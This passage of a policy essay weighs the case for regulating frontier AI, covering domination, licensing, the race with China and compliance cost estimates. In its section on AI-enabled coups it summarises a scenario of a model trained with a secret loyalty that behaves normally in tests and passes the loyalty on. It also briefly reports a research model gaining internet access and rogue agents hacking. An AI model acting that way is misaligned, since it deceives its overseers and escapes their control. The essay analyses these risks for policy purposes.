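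Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties, and Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, so the firms in their models always obey. Real companies can compare the cost of obeying with the expected cost of a breach. With a $1 million penalty and a one-in-ten chance of detection, a breach costs $100,000 on average. A company that cared only about money would ignore any duty that cost more than that to meet, unless it feared bad publicity. The mutual gains that Laufer and colleagues derive from binding both firms would then disappear, because neither firm could count on the other to comply.

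## Arguments about private power, state power and foreign rivals

Economic models add up harms and profits but leave out who gets to decide, which is what much of the political dispute is about. Two people can agree on how dangerous an AI model is and still disagree about whether they would rather leave the decision to a company, a government office or, if their country falls behind, a foreign state.

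### Domination and private government

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in choices the other could make.

The complaint applies even if the holder never uses the power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the standard example of a slave whose master is kind and mostly leaves him alone. The slave may reduce the interference further by studying his master's moods, but he is no freer, because the master could start whipping him tomorrow. The remedy is to take away the master's power, because he would still have it even if he became kinder. A developer's good record therefore does not answer this complaint, though it is a fair answer to the complaint that the developer does harm.

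Power can also be broad without dominating anyone. Congress gives the Federal Reserve broad discretion, and this reduces nobody's freedom so long as the bank answers to goals and limits that everyone understands. Philosophers disagree about when power is arbitrary. On a procedural view, it stops being arbitrary when effective, publicly known rules control it and would still do so if circumstances changed. On a democratic view, the people affected have to control it themselves, directly or indirectly. In Pettit's example, Bob can refuse Andrea a drink, but only because she gave him the keys to her alcohol cupboard and told him not to return them without 24 hours' notice.

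Some critics reply that non-domination is just an obscure name for being secure against interference. If they are right, a company that is very unlikely to abuse its power poses a very small problem, and the dispute is again about how likely abuse is. Pettit answers that a person with a reliably gentle master still has a master, so on his view a legal check has value even when it prevents no abuse.

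Non-domination can't be all that matters, though. A community could regulate its members' lives in minute detail under fair and well-known rules, and few people would want to live there. Critics of regulation can therefore object that a rule interferes too much even if nobody is abusing it.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson applied similar ideas to companies in *Private Government* (2017). She argues that an employer governs its workers because it gives orders and punishes disobedience. She calls this government private when the workers have no say in it and no right to an explanation. The blog emptywheel quotes her description of a free person as someone not subject to another's "arbitrary and unaccountable will". Anderson answers the objection that workers can always resign by saying that nobody would call a dictator's subjects free just because they could emigrate.

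Her main subject is the workplace, so extending the idea to customers and the public takes an extra step, which OpenAI's chief global affairs officer has more or less taken. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks", described this as private governance and asked Congress to replace it with mandatory rules. OpenAI has an interest in the request because it hopes to influence those rules, but Lehane's description is hard to dispute.

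### Who can already stop a developer

Pettit's definition fits a frontier developer best where the company makes deliberate decisions about people who depend on it. It chooses who may use its best models and on what terms, and it can change a model after customers have built a business on it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, the former White House adviser Dean Ball complains that Anthropic's safeguards degraded the output of its Fable model. Customers had no vote on those safeguards, whatever their purpose. Ball regards them as an anti-competitive move presented as safety, but his reading of the motive deserves some caution because he was about to join OpenAI, a rival, as Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported.

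The definition fits accidents less well. For Pettit, as Hamilton explains, unjust interference is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer has exposed the patients to a danger they never accepted. That may be just as serious, but it is not interference in Pettit's sense. The American frontier laws deal mostly with this kind of danger. The domination argument supports them only indirectly, because the developer knowingly picks a level of risk for other people, who cannot challenge its choice.

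Several groups can already make a developer reconsider its decisions. Customers can leave, although R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* reports that businesses building on large models all complain of high switching costs. Anderson's point about emigration also applies, particularly when the few alternatives behave similarly.

Competition puts some limit on prices and bad service because customers can switch companies. But it may make safety worse, as it does in the race models. Investors can replace managers or refuse to provide more money, but they do so to protect their returns.

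Staff have more power than either, because so few people can do the work. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, most employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. Staff can therefore overrule a board, but they did so to restore a chief executive, and nothing obliges them to use that power on the public's behalf.

Courts can order a company to pay for harm or stop causing it, but they generally act after the damage, and only for someone who can prove what caused it. The hospital would have to show that the attackers could not have succeeded without the model, and much of the evidence would be in the developer's records. Together, these checks protect people with money or a job at stake in the company much better than they protect everyone else.

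### What disclosure changes

A rule that makes a developer publish its plans reduces domination only when somebody can use the information to impose consequences for abuse. In a passage that Hamilton quotes, Pettit says freedom requires that no doorkeeper can close a door "more or less without cost".

California's law partly does this, because the Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. On the procedural view, this makes the framework a publicly known rule with some legal force. But the developer can rewrite the framework, and may weaken it just when commercial pressure is greatest and the public needs its protection. The penalty is also small enough that the largest developers could break the framework almost "without cost".

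The law does worse on the democratic view, because the public has no say in what a framework contains and cannot see the summaries of risk from internal use. Voters do have some control, though it is slow. They can replace the Attorney General or press legislators for a stricter law, and published frameworks give them better grounds for doing so.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) offers a more practical test. An independent body such as a central bank avoids dominating people to the extent that others can monitor, contest and override its decisions. The article is about superintelligent AI, but the test also works for companies. California can partly monitor a developer and contest its conduct in court, but it cannot override a decision to release a model. The EU's AI Office formally has all three powers. The article also warns that such powers stop working once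 the supervised party is far more capable than its supervisors. A regulator that cannot test models itself already has a mild form of this problem.

So disclosure with a modest penalty reduces domination a little. Domination would fall further if the penalty rose with the company's revenue, or if a developer needed someone else's agreement before weakening its framework. Both changes would also give officials more power, which is what worries Ball.

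### Seizing power with AI

Someone who wants to take over a country by force has always needed many other people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing those people's work.

They describe three dangers. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone inside a developer could train a secret loyalty into a model. The model would behave normally in tests and might pass the loyalty on to successors it helped to build. Finally, a few people could keep exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The person seizing power could be the head of an AI company, a president or a general.

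In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, an essay for OpenAI's blog, Ball (2026) accepts much of this as it applies to governments. He argues that rulers have always depended on soldiers willing to serve and workers whose wages they could tax. If machines supply both the force and the revenue, a government may no longer need to bargain with its people, even if it still holds elections. He considers concentration of power the largest long-run risk from AI.

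Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the argument depends on whether the mechanism is plausible. A full AI coup would require AI that can replace most of the people a government relies on, including soldiers and police. A partial one, in which AI helps a small group hack, plan and spread propaganda while ordinary supporters do the rest, would require much less capable AI. The risk is also hard to quantify, because it depends on what a few people would do with an opportunity no one has had before.

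Current laws were not written with the use of AI to seize power in mind. A bloodless seizure might cause too little death, injury or property damage to count as a catastrophe under California law. The state's list of dangers includes a model that evades its developer's control, but a model that secretly served the developer's chief executive might never do that. The EU's list comes closer to covering such cases because it includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

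Davidson and colleagues' recommendations include checking models for secret loyalties, making rules about how insiders may use them and giving more than one group access to the strongest systems. All of these concern what happens inside a company. Ball similarly says in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution that developers will increasingly make their most important decisions before release, out of reach of rules that apply only at release. California's summaries of internal risks are a partial exception, though a conspirator would probably leave things out.

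A government that took control of the AI laboratories to prevent a coup by a company would make a coup of its own easier. Davidson and colleagues' argument therefore supports dividing control of AI, and it supports regulation only if the regulator is also accountable to someone.

### Licensing and the power of the state

Under a licensing system, a developer needs official approval before it acts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how such a system could grow out of lighter rules. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a structured argument that a run was safe enough, and eventually might have to wait for permission. Regulators could also hold back a finished model until it passed independent tests, and governments could deny advanced chips to any company that refused to take part. Even the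 EU, which can order a model off the market, does not require approval beforehand.

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball calls licensing "simply too deep a concentration of power" over such a basic technology. He doubts that one body could understand every risk of a general-purpose tool, and expects both the industry and its opponents to pressure that body.

He had set out the mechanism two years earlier in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, about the California bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. Suppose a state creates an agency to guard against AI catastrophes, and no catastrophe comes. Its staff want to prove their worth. Meanwhile, parents start using AI to teach their children at home, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions complain to legislators. The agency has no authority over schools, but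 it does regulate the models the parents use. It reviews the developer's safety paperwork again, decides it is inadequate and encourages a lawsuit. Grateful legislators then give the agency more staff and wider powers, and all of this can happen without anyone being corrupt.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, extends the argument to doctors, lawyers, media companies and other groups whose income AI threatens. A single regulator would give them one place to apply pressure. They might ask it to require a licensed professional to review AI advice. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts publicly instead of leaving them to an office meant to handle technical matters.

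The story is plausible, but it is a thought experiment, and Ball's paper contains some evidence against it. He complains that the federal bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has outdated computers and too little money, even though both parties support its work. An agency that cannot afford its existing duties is poorly placed to take on new ones. A reader of the newsletter also objected that a state with no AI agency may pass a much worse law in the panic after a scandal.

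The argument is also narrower than its frequent use against regulation suggests, and Ball rejects a hands-off approach. He praises the California and New York laws as light-touch, and wants a national transparency standard, government testing for security risks and private organisations to check developers' claims. Ball (2025), writing with Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment, also prefers rules for large developers as companies to rules for particular models or uses. This suits a concern about power because companies hold that power.

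His warning about expanding agencies applies to one of the laws he praises. New York's new office can write further rules, so it could grow in the way he describes, while California's law gives officials less discretion.

Ball proposes several private regulators instead of a single one. The government would authorise and oversee them, and developers could choose whether to join. Those that joined would have to meet a higher standard of care, and in return people harmed by a user's misuse of the model could not sue them. Competition might keep the regulators efficient, and no interest group could capture them all. But developers would choose their own regulators and would have an incentive to choose lenient ones, though Ball includes safeguards against this. The larger drawback is that victims would lose access to the courts, one of the few existing checks that people outside the companies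 can use.

Ball worries about secrecy as much as formal powers. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview, he criticises a voluntary federal programme in which intelligence agencies test models against classified standards before release, because the public could not tell whether the government was checking for real dangers or punishing a company it disliked. That would be state domination by Pettit's definition, even if the officials behaved well.

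Licensing can strengthen companies as well as officials. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that strict licences would concentrate power unsustainably and might not make AI safer. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but objects that a handful of private companies increasingly decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier. He wants a research commons with enough resources to compete. That would reduce the companies' power without handing it to a regulator, but it would also give more people access to dangerous capabilities.

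### The case for not asking permission

*Permissionless Innovation* (2014), by the American policy analyst Adam Thierer, is the most influential statement of a more general objection. Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. He thinks society can deal with most problems as they arise, through lawsuits, existing laws, competition and changes in habits. He objects to making inventors prove in advance that a product is safe, because nobody can know enough to do so until people use it.

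The argument is about lives as well as profits. If an AI-designed drug would save 10,000 people a year (an invented figure), a rule that delayed it by six months would lead to 5,000 preventable deaths, though nobody could identify the victims. Officials also have more reason to delay than to approve, because they may lose their jobs for approving a dangerous product but are rarely criticized for holding up a good one for a year. They therefore tend to be too cautious, even when everyone involved means well.

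Critics of American drug regulation have made this complaint for decades. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes how, after Congress tightened the rules on new medicines in 1962, critics repeatedly blamed the stricter reviews for a "drug lag" that kept useful treatments from patients. A similar lag in AI could do more harm, because AI is a tool for making other discoveries, and delaying it would delay those discoveries too.

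The argument about unaccountable power also applies to regulators. A patient who cannot get a treatment because an official has not approved it is subject to that official's decision, usually with no practical way to challenge it. People who speak for the victims of reckless companies should count that patient too.

These arguments make a strong case against a general requirement for permission, but a weaker one against rules aimed at the kind of disaster the frontier laws address. Learning from mistakes works when the mistakes are survivable and the people who make them suffer the consequences. Thierer himself allows for restrictions where the evidence of severe harm is strong. In the invented example, the six-month delay would be justified if it lowered the probability of a million-death disaster by more than half a percentage point. Reasonable people will disagree about whether a given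 rule does that, because no one can measure such a small change in the probability of such a rare event.

Medical researchers waiting for a new model would keep using the old one, so they would lose only the new model's added benefit during the delay. That loss could still be large if models were improving quickly. A law like California's, which doesn't make developers wait for approval, is compatible with permissionless innovation as Thierer defines it, unless paperwork or fear of lawsuits slows developers down.

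### The lead over China

Other critics worry more about China than about companies or officials at home. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the United States should "outrace them in innovation" instead of burdening developers with European-style rules. This argument deserves serious consideration on grounds of accountability as well as national pride. An American who distrusts OpenAI can sue it, vote for stricter laws or complain to a regulator, but none of these would work against the Chinese Communist Party. If the choice really were between an unaccountable American company and an unaccountable foreign government, many people who dislike both would choose the company.

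Abiri (2025), who teaches law at Peking University, disputes that this is the choice. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* says that giving up safety rules to win the race makes sense only if three assumptions all hold: a lead will last, rules slow developers enough to matter, and winning without safeguards makes a country safer.

On the first, he points to how quickly Chinese developers caught up. In a ranking based on users' preferences between chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This happened even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Methods spread through published research, leaked or openly released models, and people changing jobs.

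Those figures are almost two years old, and a ranking of how pleasant models are to talk to is weak evidence of their skill at cyberattacks or weapons design. A short lead may also matter more than it used to. Lehane writes that AI already speeds up parts of the research behind the next generation of models, and if that effect became strong enough, a company a few months ahead might extend its lead. Abiri accepts that giving up oversight could be rational if a year's lead brought a decisive advantage, but he doubts that it would.

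On the second assumption, he observes that China regulates its own developers. Since 2023 it has required security assessments for public generative AI services, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while officials completed one. Most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. The rules enforce political censorship as well as safety, so they are not a model for a democracy, but they do undermine the idea that Chinese developers face no regulatory burden. Abiri also argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation, citing the US Food and Drug Administration, whose median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress introduced reforms that included industry fees. This example shows that a well-funded regulator works faster than a poorly funded one, but it does not show that innovation is faster with a review than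 without one.

He thinks the third assumption fails because a capability built in haste spreads to other countries. If a rival can steal or copy it within months, the country that raced ahead has helped to arm its adversary. Even someone who cares only about beating China therefore has a good reason to want some rules. California, for example, requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased model weights, and better protection preserves a lead.

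The strength of the China argument depends on the rule and on what work has to stop while a developer complies. Suppose, using invented figures, that an American developer is six months ahead of a Chinese one and that both produce a new generation of models every six months. If a safety review delays each release by a month while work on the next model continues, the lead falls to five months and stays there. If the developer must wait a month for a permit before starting each new generation, every generation takes seven months, and the lead is gone after six generations. A duty to publish a framework and report incidents need not delay either development or release.

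| Rule | Lead after one generation | Lead after six generations |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and report incidents, with no waiting | 6 months | 6 months |
| One-month review before each release, while other work continues | 5 months | 5 months |
| One-month wait for a permit before starting each generation | 5 months | None |

The argument about China is therefore a serious objection to Belfield's training permits but a weak one to the state laws now in force, unless complying with those laws takes far more time than their text suggests. OpenAI appears to have moved towards the same conclusion. According to Abiri, it told the federal government in March 2025 that state rules could undermine national security. By September 2026, Lehane was listing the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the company had supported.

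Abiri's evidence about how fast AI spreads is also a problem for supporters of regulation. If foreign developers can match an American model within months and publish its equivalent for anyone to download, an American safety rule protects the public only for those months unless other countries adopt similar rules. Those months still help if hospitals and power companies use them to repair their software. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, whom Lehane quotes, calls this period the "defenders window".

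## Estimates of compliance cost and delay

The objections about slower growth and a lost lead over China depend on how much money and time compliance takes. Published estimates of the cost of complying with AI rules range from less than a thousandth to about a sixth of a model's cost. Much of the gap arises because the estimates cover different rules and firms.

### How an estimate is built

Most official estimates use the Standard Cost Model, a method that began in the Netherlands and spread across the EU. An analyst lists the tasks a rule creates, estimates the hours each will take, multiplies by an hourly wage and adds the cost of anything the firm has to buy. The analyst then multiplies by the number of firms or products to get a total, and subtracts the cost of what firms would do without the rule ("business as usual").

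Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, applied this method to the European Commission's plans for the AI Act. They estimated the cost of meeting five requirements for "high-risk" systems (training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness) for a hypothetical system that costs €170,000 to develop. The tasks would take about 343 hours, which at €32 an hour comes to €10,977 a year. Extra staff, security testing and data would add €18,300, bringing the total to €29,277, or 17% of the development cost. They expected existing practice and growing experience to reduce costs by about 36% by 2025, to roughly €18,700, or 11% of the development cost.

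Each of these inputs can be wrong, and the errors multiply. The €170,000 comes from price ranges on commercial websites. The wage is an average for information and communication workers, but a specialist lawyer or safety researcher costs several times as much. Renda and colleagues left out outside legal advice because it varies so much between firms. Business as usual may be the hardest input to estimate, because the firms that know what they already do have a reason to understate it.

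*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an American Enterprise Institute article, shows how much estimates of compliance cost depend on the assumed hourly wage. California's economists estimated that a risk assessment under new privacy rules would take a business 120 hours in the first year and cost $6,768, at $56.40 an hour. At a consultant's rate of $148 an hour, the same work would cost $17,760.

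However, the method Rinehart describes does not explain his ten-year total for these assessments, which he puts at $4 billion to $7 billion on the official numbers. The official figures he quotes are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. These add up to less than $800 million over ten years, so his total is eight or nine times as high.

Government estimates are no more reliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which the US Government Accountability Office examined 200 federal estimates of paperwork burdens. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

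### Where the 17% and the €400,000 came from

Two figures for the cost of the EU AI Act have circulated since 2021. The first is in the title of Mueller's press release for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. Mueller also warned there that a small or mid-sized firm using a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000.

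The €31 billion appears to be 17% of Europe's total expected investment in AI. CEPS, the think tank that led the original study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17% applies only to high-risk systems, and only to firms that don't already meet any of the requirements. The study assumed that 10% of systems would be high-risk. Taking 10% of the 17%, then reducing the result by 36% to account for existing practice and experience, gives about 1.1% of all AI spending. A Commission official made a similar objection about high-risk systems to Tech Monitor.

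CEPS thinks Mueller reached €400,000 by adding two of its estimates: up to €330,000 to set up a quality management system (the written procedures by which a company checks its own work) and another €71,400 a year to maintain it. A company pays all of this only if it sells a high-risk product and has no such system yet, and it can spread the cost over later products. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defended including the system's cost, while Commission staff called that "misleading" because most companies making AI already had one. A start-up does face this cost with its first product, but the figure is a poor estimate for a typical firm.

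As the figures spread, sources dropped the conditions attached to them. A headline in DataGuidance's *EU* described the 17% as a share of "total AI investment costs", and The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* reused Mueller's total. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, repeated both the 17% and the €400,000, though they applied the 17% only to affected systems. Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* reports that the trade association DIGITALEUROPE now puts the Act's cost at €3.3 billion a year. This figure matches the top of the range Renda and colleagues gave for 2025 and may come from it.

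These numbers concern products such as software that assesses students, which come under the Act's postponed high-risk rules. None of them measures the cost of regulating frontier models, so the 17% figure is not an estimate of the cost of the duties that the AI Office's new powers cover.

### A nearly fixed cost

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) came out in December 2023, while EU negotiators were still arguing over the text. For general-purpose models, it estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, a European Parliament draft that the group considered the strictest version under negotiation. The final Act imposes different duties, so the estimate is now useful mainly for its method.

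The group assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for three months to test a model trained with 10^24 operations. Three would earn €200,000 a year and two about €425,000, the highest salary it could find for such work. Each tenfold increase in computation would lengthen the testing by a third. Outside experts would charge $3,000 a day, and the documents and quality management system would cost a flat €360,000.

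| Training computation | Internal tests | Outside tests | Documents and quality management | Total | Investment in the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €0.36 million | €0.10 million | €0.36 million | €0.82 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €0.48 million | €0.14 million | €0.36 million | €0.98 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €0.64 million | €0.41 million | €0.36 million | €1.41 million | €1.99 billion | 0.07% |

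From the smallest model to the largest, investment grows 33-fold, while the compliance cost grows by only about 70%. The same €0.82 million compliance cost would be 16% of the investment in a €5 million model. The economic case for thresholds is that a duty a large developer would hardly notice could determine whether a small one builds a model.

Renda and colleagues instead assumed that cost rises in proportion to a system's value. Their 17% rate would put the cost for the €1.99 billion model at about €343 million, more than 240 times The Future Society's figure. Assuming a nearly fixed cost is more realistic for documents, which do not get ten times longer when a model costs ten times as much, but that assumption is less reliable for testing and monitoring.

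The shares also look small partly because The Future Society counts the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for later models. If only a fifth of the hardware cost were assigned to each model, the shares would still be modest, at about 1.8% for the smallest model and 0.32% for the largest. The more serious problem is that the estimate leaves out the cost of delay and the cost of changing a model that fails its tests.

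The Future Society wants stricter rules and used its results to argue for them, so it had a reason to prefer low numbers. But several of its assumptions raised its estimates, including San Francisco salaries and a 90% failure rate for the largest models at their first outside evaluation. Most of its flat €360,000 is the same €330,000 for a quality management system that is included in Mueller's €400,000 figure. Critics and supporters reached very different conclusions partly because they divided the same cost by different amounts.

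### Hours for a federal reporting rule

American officials estimated the compliance time for a rule much closer to the present state laws. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, proposed that companies training models above 10^26 operations, or owning very large computing clusters, report to it every quarter. It expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year in total for no more than 15 companies, which Rinehart calculates as 333 hours each.

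The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) all told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. Peko Wan, who runs the cryptocurrency payments company Pundi X, suggested a compliance cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company.

Rinehart also asked three language models to act as compliance officers and guess how many hours compliance would take in the first year. ChatGPT gave 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart, who calls all the estimates "heroic", concludes that official projections may be too optimistic, but one of the three guesses is below the official figure and another is close to it. Language models have no records of how long the work took, so their guesses are weak evidence in either direction.

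The disagreement over hours matters less in dollar terms. At $100.61 an hour, the rate California's economists used for lawyers, 333 hours cost about $33,500 and 1,140 hours about $115,000. Wan's highest figure is still less than 0.2% of the revenue of a company at California's $500 million threshold. Even if the bureau's estimate were 20 times too low, the reports would not be a serious expense for a frontier developer.

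### SB 53 and the price of an audit

Officials have mostly estimated what California's SB 53 costs the state. The Department of Justice is seeking $4.3 million in one-time and continuing funds for its new duties under the law, according to Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*. This figure covers the department's costs and does not measure what developers spend.

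A committee analysis for the California Assembly pointed out that the law sets no safety standard of its own, so large developers' extra costs are probably low. In a hypothetical case where a developer needs ten more staff at $500,000 each, the $5 million cost would be 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.05% for one that takes in $10 billion. Ten is probably more than they would need, because large developers already had safety frameworks.

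The cost of audits is harder to estimate. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required them, but only from 2030, so that an industry of AI auditors could grow first, according to another California Assembly analysis. The final law left them out. Illinois will require them from 2028. The Future Society's estimate of €0.10 million to €0.41 million for outside evaluation is only a rough guide, because testing a model differs from auditing a company's compliance. Early audits may also be expensive. Renda and colleagues warned in 2021 that bodies qualified to certify AI products were in extremely short supply, and that the first years could cost much more than later ones.

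Stronger regulators would also cost more. A proposed ballot measure would create a California commission that could certify frontier companies' safety plans and, in limited circumstances, delay increases in their models' capabilities. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expects the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, paid for by fees and penalties on companies. A company's yearly charge could reach 0.5% of its revenue from California, or $5 million on revenue of $1 billion.

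Today's low compliance costs may rise once officials start punishing mistakes. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, quote HSBC's estimate that it spent $750 million to $800 million a year on complying with rules against financial crime, equal to a quarter of the operating budget of its American business. Banks face much larger penalties than the state AI laws impose, but the example shows how expensive a reporting duty can become.

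### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that preemption, a federal law overriding state AI laws, would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. CCIA lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

Of the total, $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, took a Penn Wharton forecast that AI would raise American output by 1.5% by 2035, added up the extra output for each year and multiplied it by 17.3%, the usual share that goes to federal taxes. The multiplication is correct, but he attributes all the growth that Penn Wharton expects from AI to preemption, as though AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained. Penn Wharton published its forecast of AI's effect in September 2025, after states had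 enacted the 131 AI laws that Wagener counts. The figure would be $56 billion if those laws held back a tenth of the growth, and less than $6 billion if they held back a hundredth. Wagener gives no evidence for any particular share.

The other $39 billion would come from cheaper government contracts. Wagener assumes that preemption would increase the use of AI by 20% at firms selling professional services, and that AI makes its users 15% more productive. He multiplies the two to get a 3% saving on $1.3 trillion of contracts over ten years. The calculation is correct only if 20 more workers in every 100 start using AI. If, hypothetically, 40 in 100 already used it, a 20% increase would add eight, and the saving would be $15.6 billion.

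Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had put the benefit at up to $269 billion. He then lowered his estimate of AI's effect on productivity, which reduced the saving on contracts from $65 billion to $39 billion. The total still more than doubled because he switched to another growth forecast and let the gains build up from year to year, without any new evidence about what state laws cost. A year later CCIA was still using the $600 billion figure to make its case in Washington, though Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that it rests on the group's own assumptions.

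Wagener's underlying worry about 50 sets of rules is reasonable but needs a better calculation. If every state demanded its own complete version of the work that The Future Society costed, a developer would pay €41 million on the €61 million model and €71 million on the €1.99 billion one. That would ruin the smaller developer, but the larger one could bear it. But the three frontier laws share much of their wording, and a developer can reuse most of the work. The risk is that later states will not copy their neighbours so closely.

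### The cost of waiting

Delay can easily cost more than paperwork. The largest model in The Future Society's table needs about €1.94 billion of chips and other hardware. If the hardware lasts four years, each idle day wastes about €1.3 million, almost as much as the whole compliance bill for the model. A company would normally find other work for the chips, so its loss would be smaller. But a late release also postpones income and keeps users waiting, which estimates based on staff hours leave out.

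Several pauses in 2026 give some idea of what stopping involves, although no regulator ordered them. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This came soon after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and early tests had suggested that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no amount. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

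Shortly before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made slowing down unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also paused some training by 2 September, after hacks by rogue AI agents. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

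Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that this six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the delay. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its rivals have not stopped. But the estimate comes from a forecasting model, and nobody can check it against events. It also suits the group's case for government action. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The estimate covers only dangerous capabilities, and customers may still wait the full six weeks for Anthropic's next model.

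A legal pause that binds every developer would slow the technology more than one company's voluntary pause, and would do less harm to any one company's position. In an invented example, the leading developer is three weeks ahead of its only rival. If the leader alone stops for six weeks, the rival reaches the same capabilities three weeks later than the leader would have, so the frontier moves back by three weeks and the leader ends up three weeks behind. If a rule stops both for six weeks, the frontier moves back by six weeks and the leader keeps its three-week lead.

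A company also chooses when to pause and which work to continue, so it can avoid the expensive times when a regulator might stop work. On the other hand, when a company pauses after a security failure, part of the cost is for repairs it needed anyway.

thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a request from 1,224 employees of frontier companies for the US government to support international tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already make American companies slow down with almost no preparation. Neither statement includes an estimate of what a slowdown would cost.

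### Will AI make compliance cheaper?

O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, agree that AI will do more and more of the compliance work. They expect AI systems to test other models for weaknesses, watch for incidents, write transparency reports, follow changes in the law and correspond with regulators. If they are right, any cost estimate based on today's hours and wages will become too high.

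One proposal is an "automatability trigger", in which a legislature would pass a rule now but have it take effect only when AI tools could meet it for less than a set price. An audit duty might begin, for example, once software could do most of the work for $50,000 (an invented figure). This would protect smaller firms from the high costs of the early years. Its weakness is that the rule could not take effect until capable AI existed, and capable AI may be what makes the rule necessary. Developers would also have a reason to insist that the tools were not ready.

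Automation can't remove every cost. The law professor Paul Ohm predicts that compliance costs will fall close to zero, but O'Keefe and Frazier expect more expense to remain, and they exclude physical work such as guarding a data centre. OpenAI's new monitoring system supports their view. Software checks the model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power. Staff handle only the most serious alerts, yet OpenAI estimates that the system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If that work cost $1 billion, monitoring it would cost $200 million, far more than any of the estimates for documents and reports.

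OpenAI chose to do this monitoring, so under the Standard Cost Model a law requiring it would add almost nothing to the company's costs. That estimate would leave out the loss of the option to stop monitoring if it became too expensive or a rival managed without it. The option matters to OpenAI, and removing it is much of what supporters of enforcement want.

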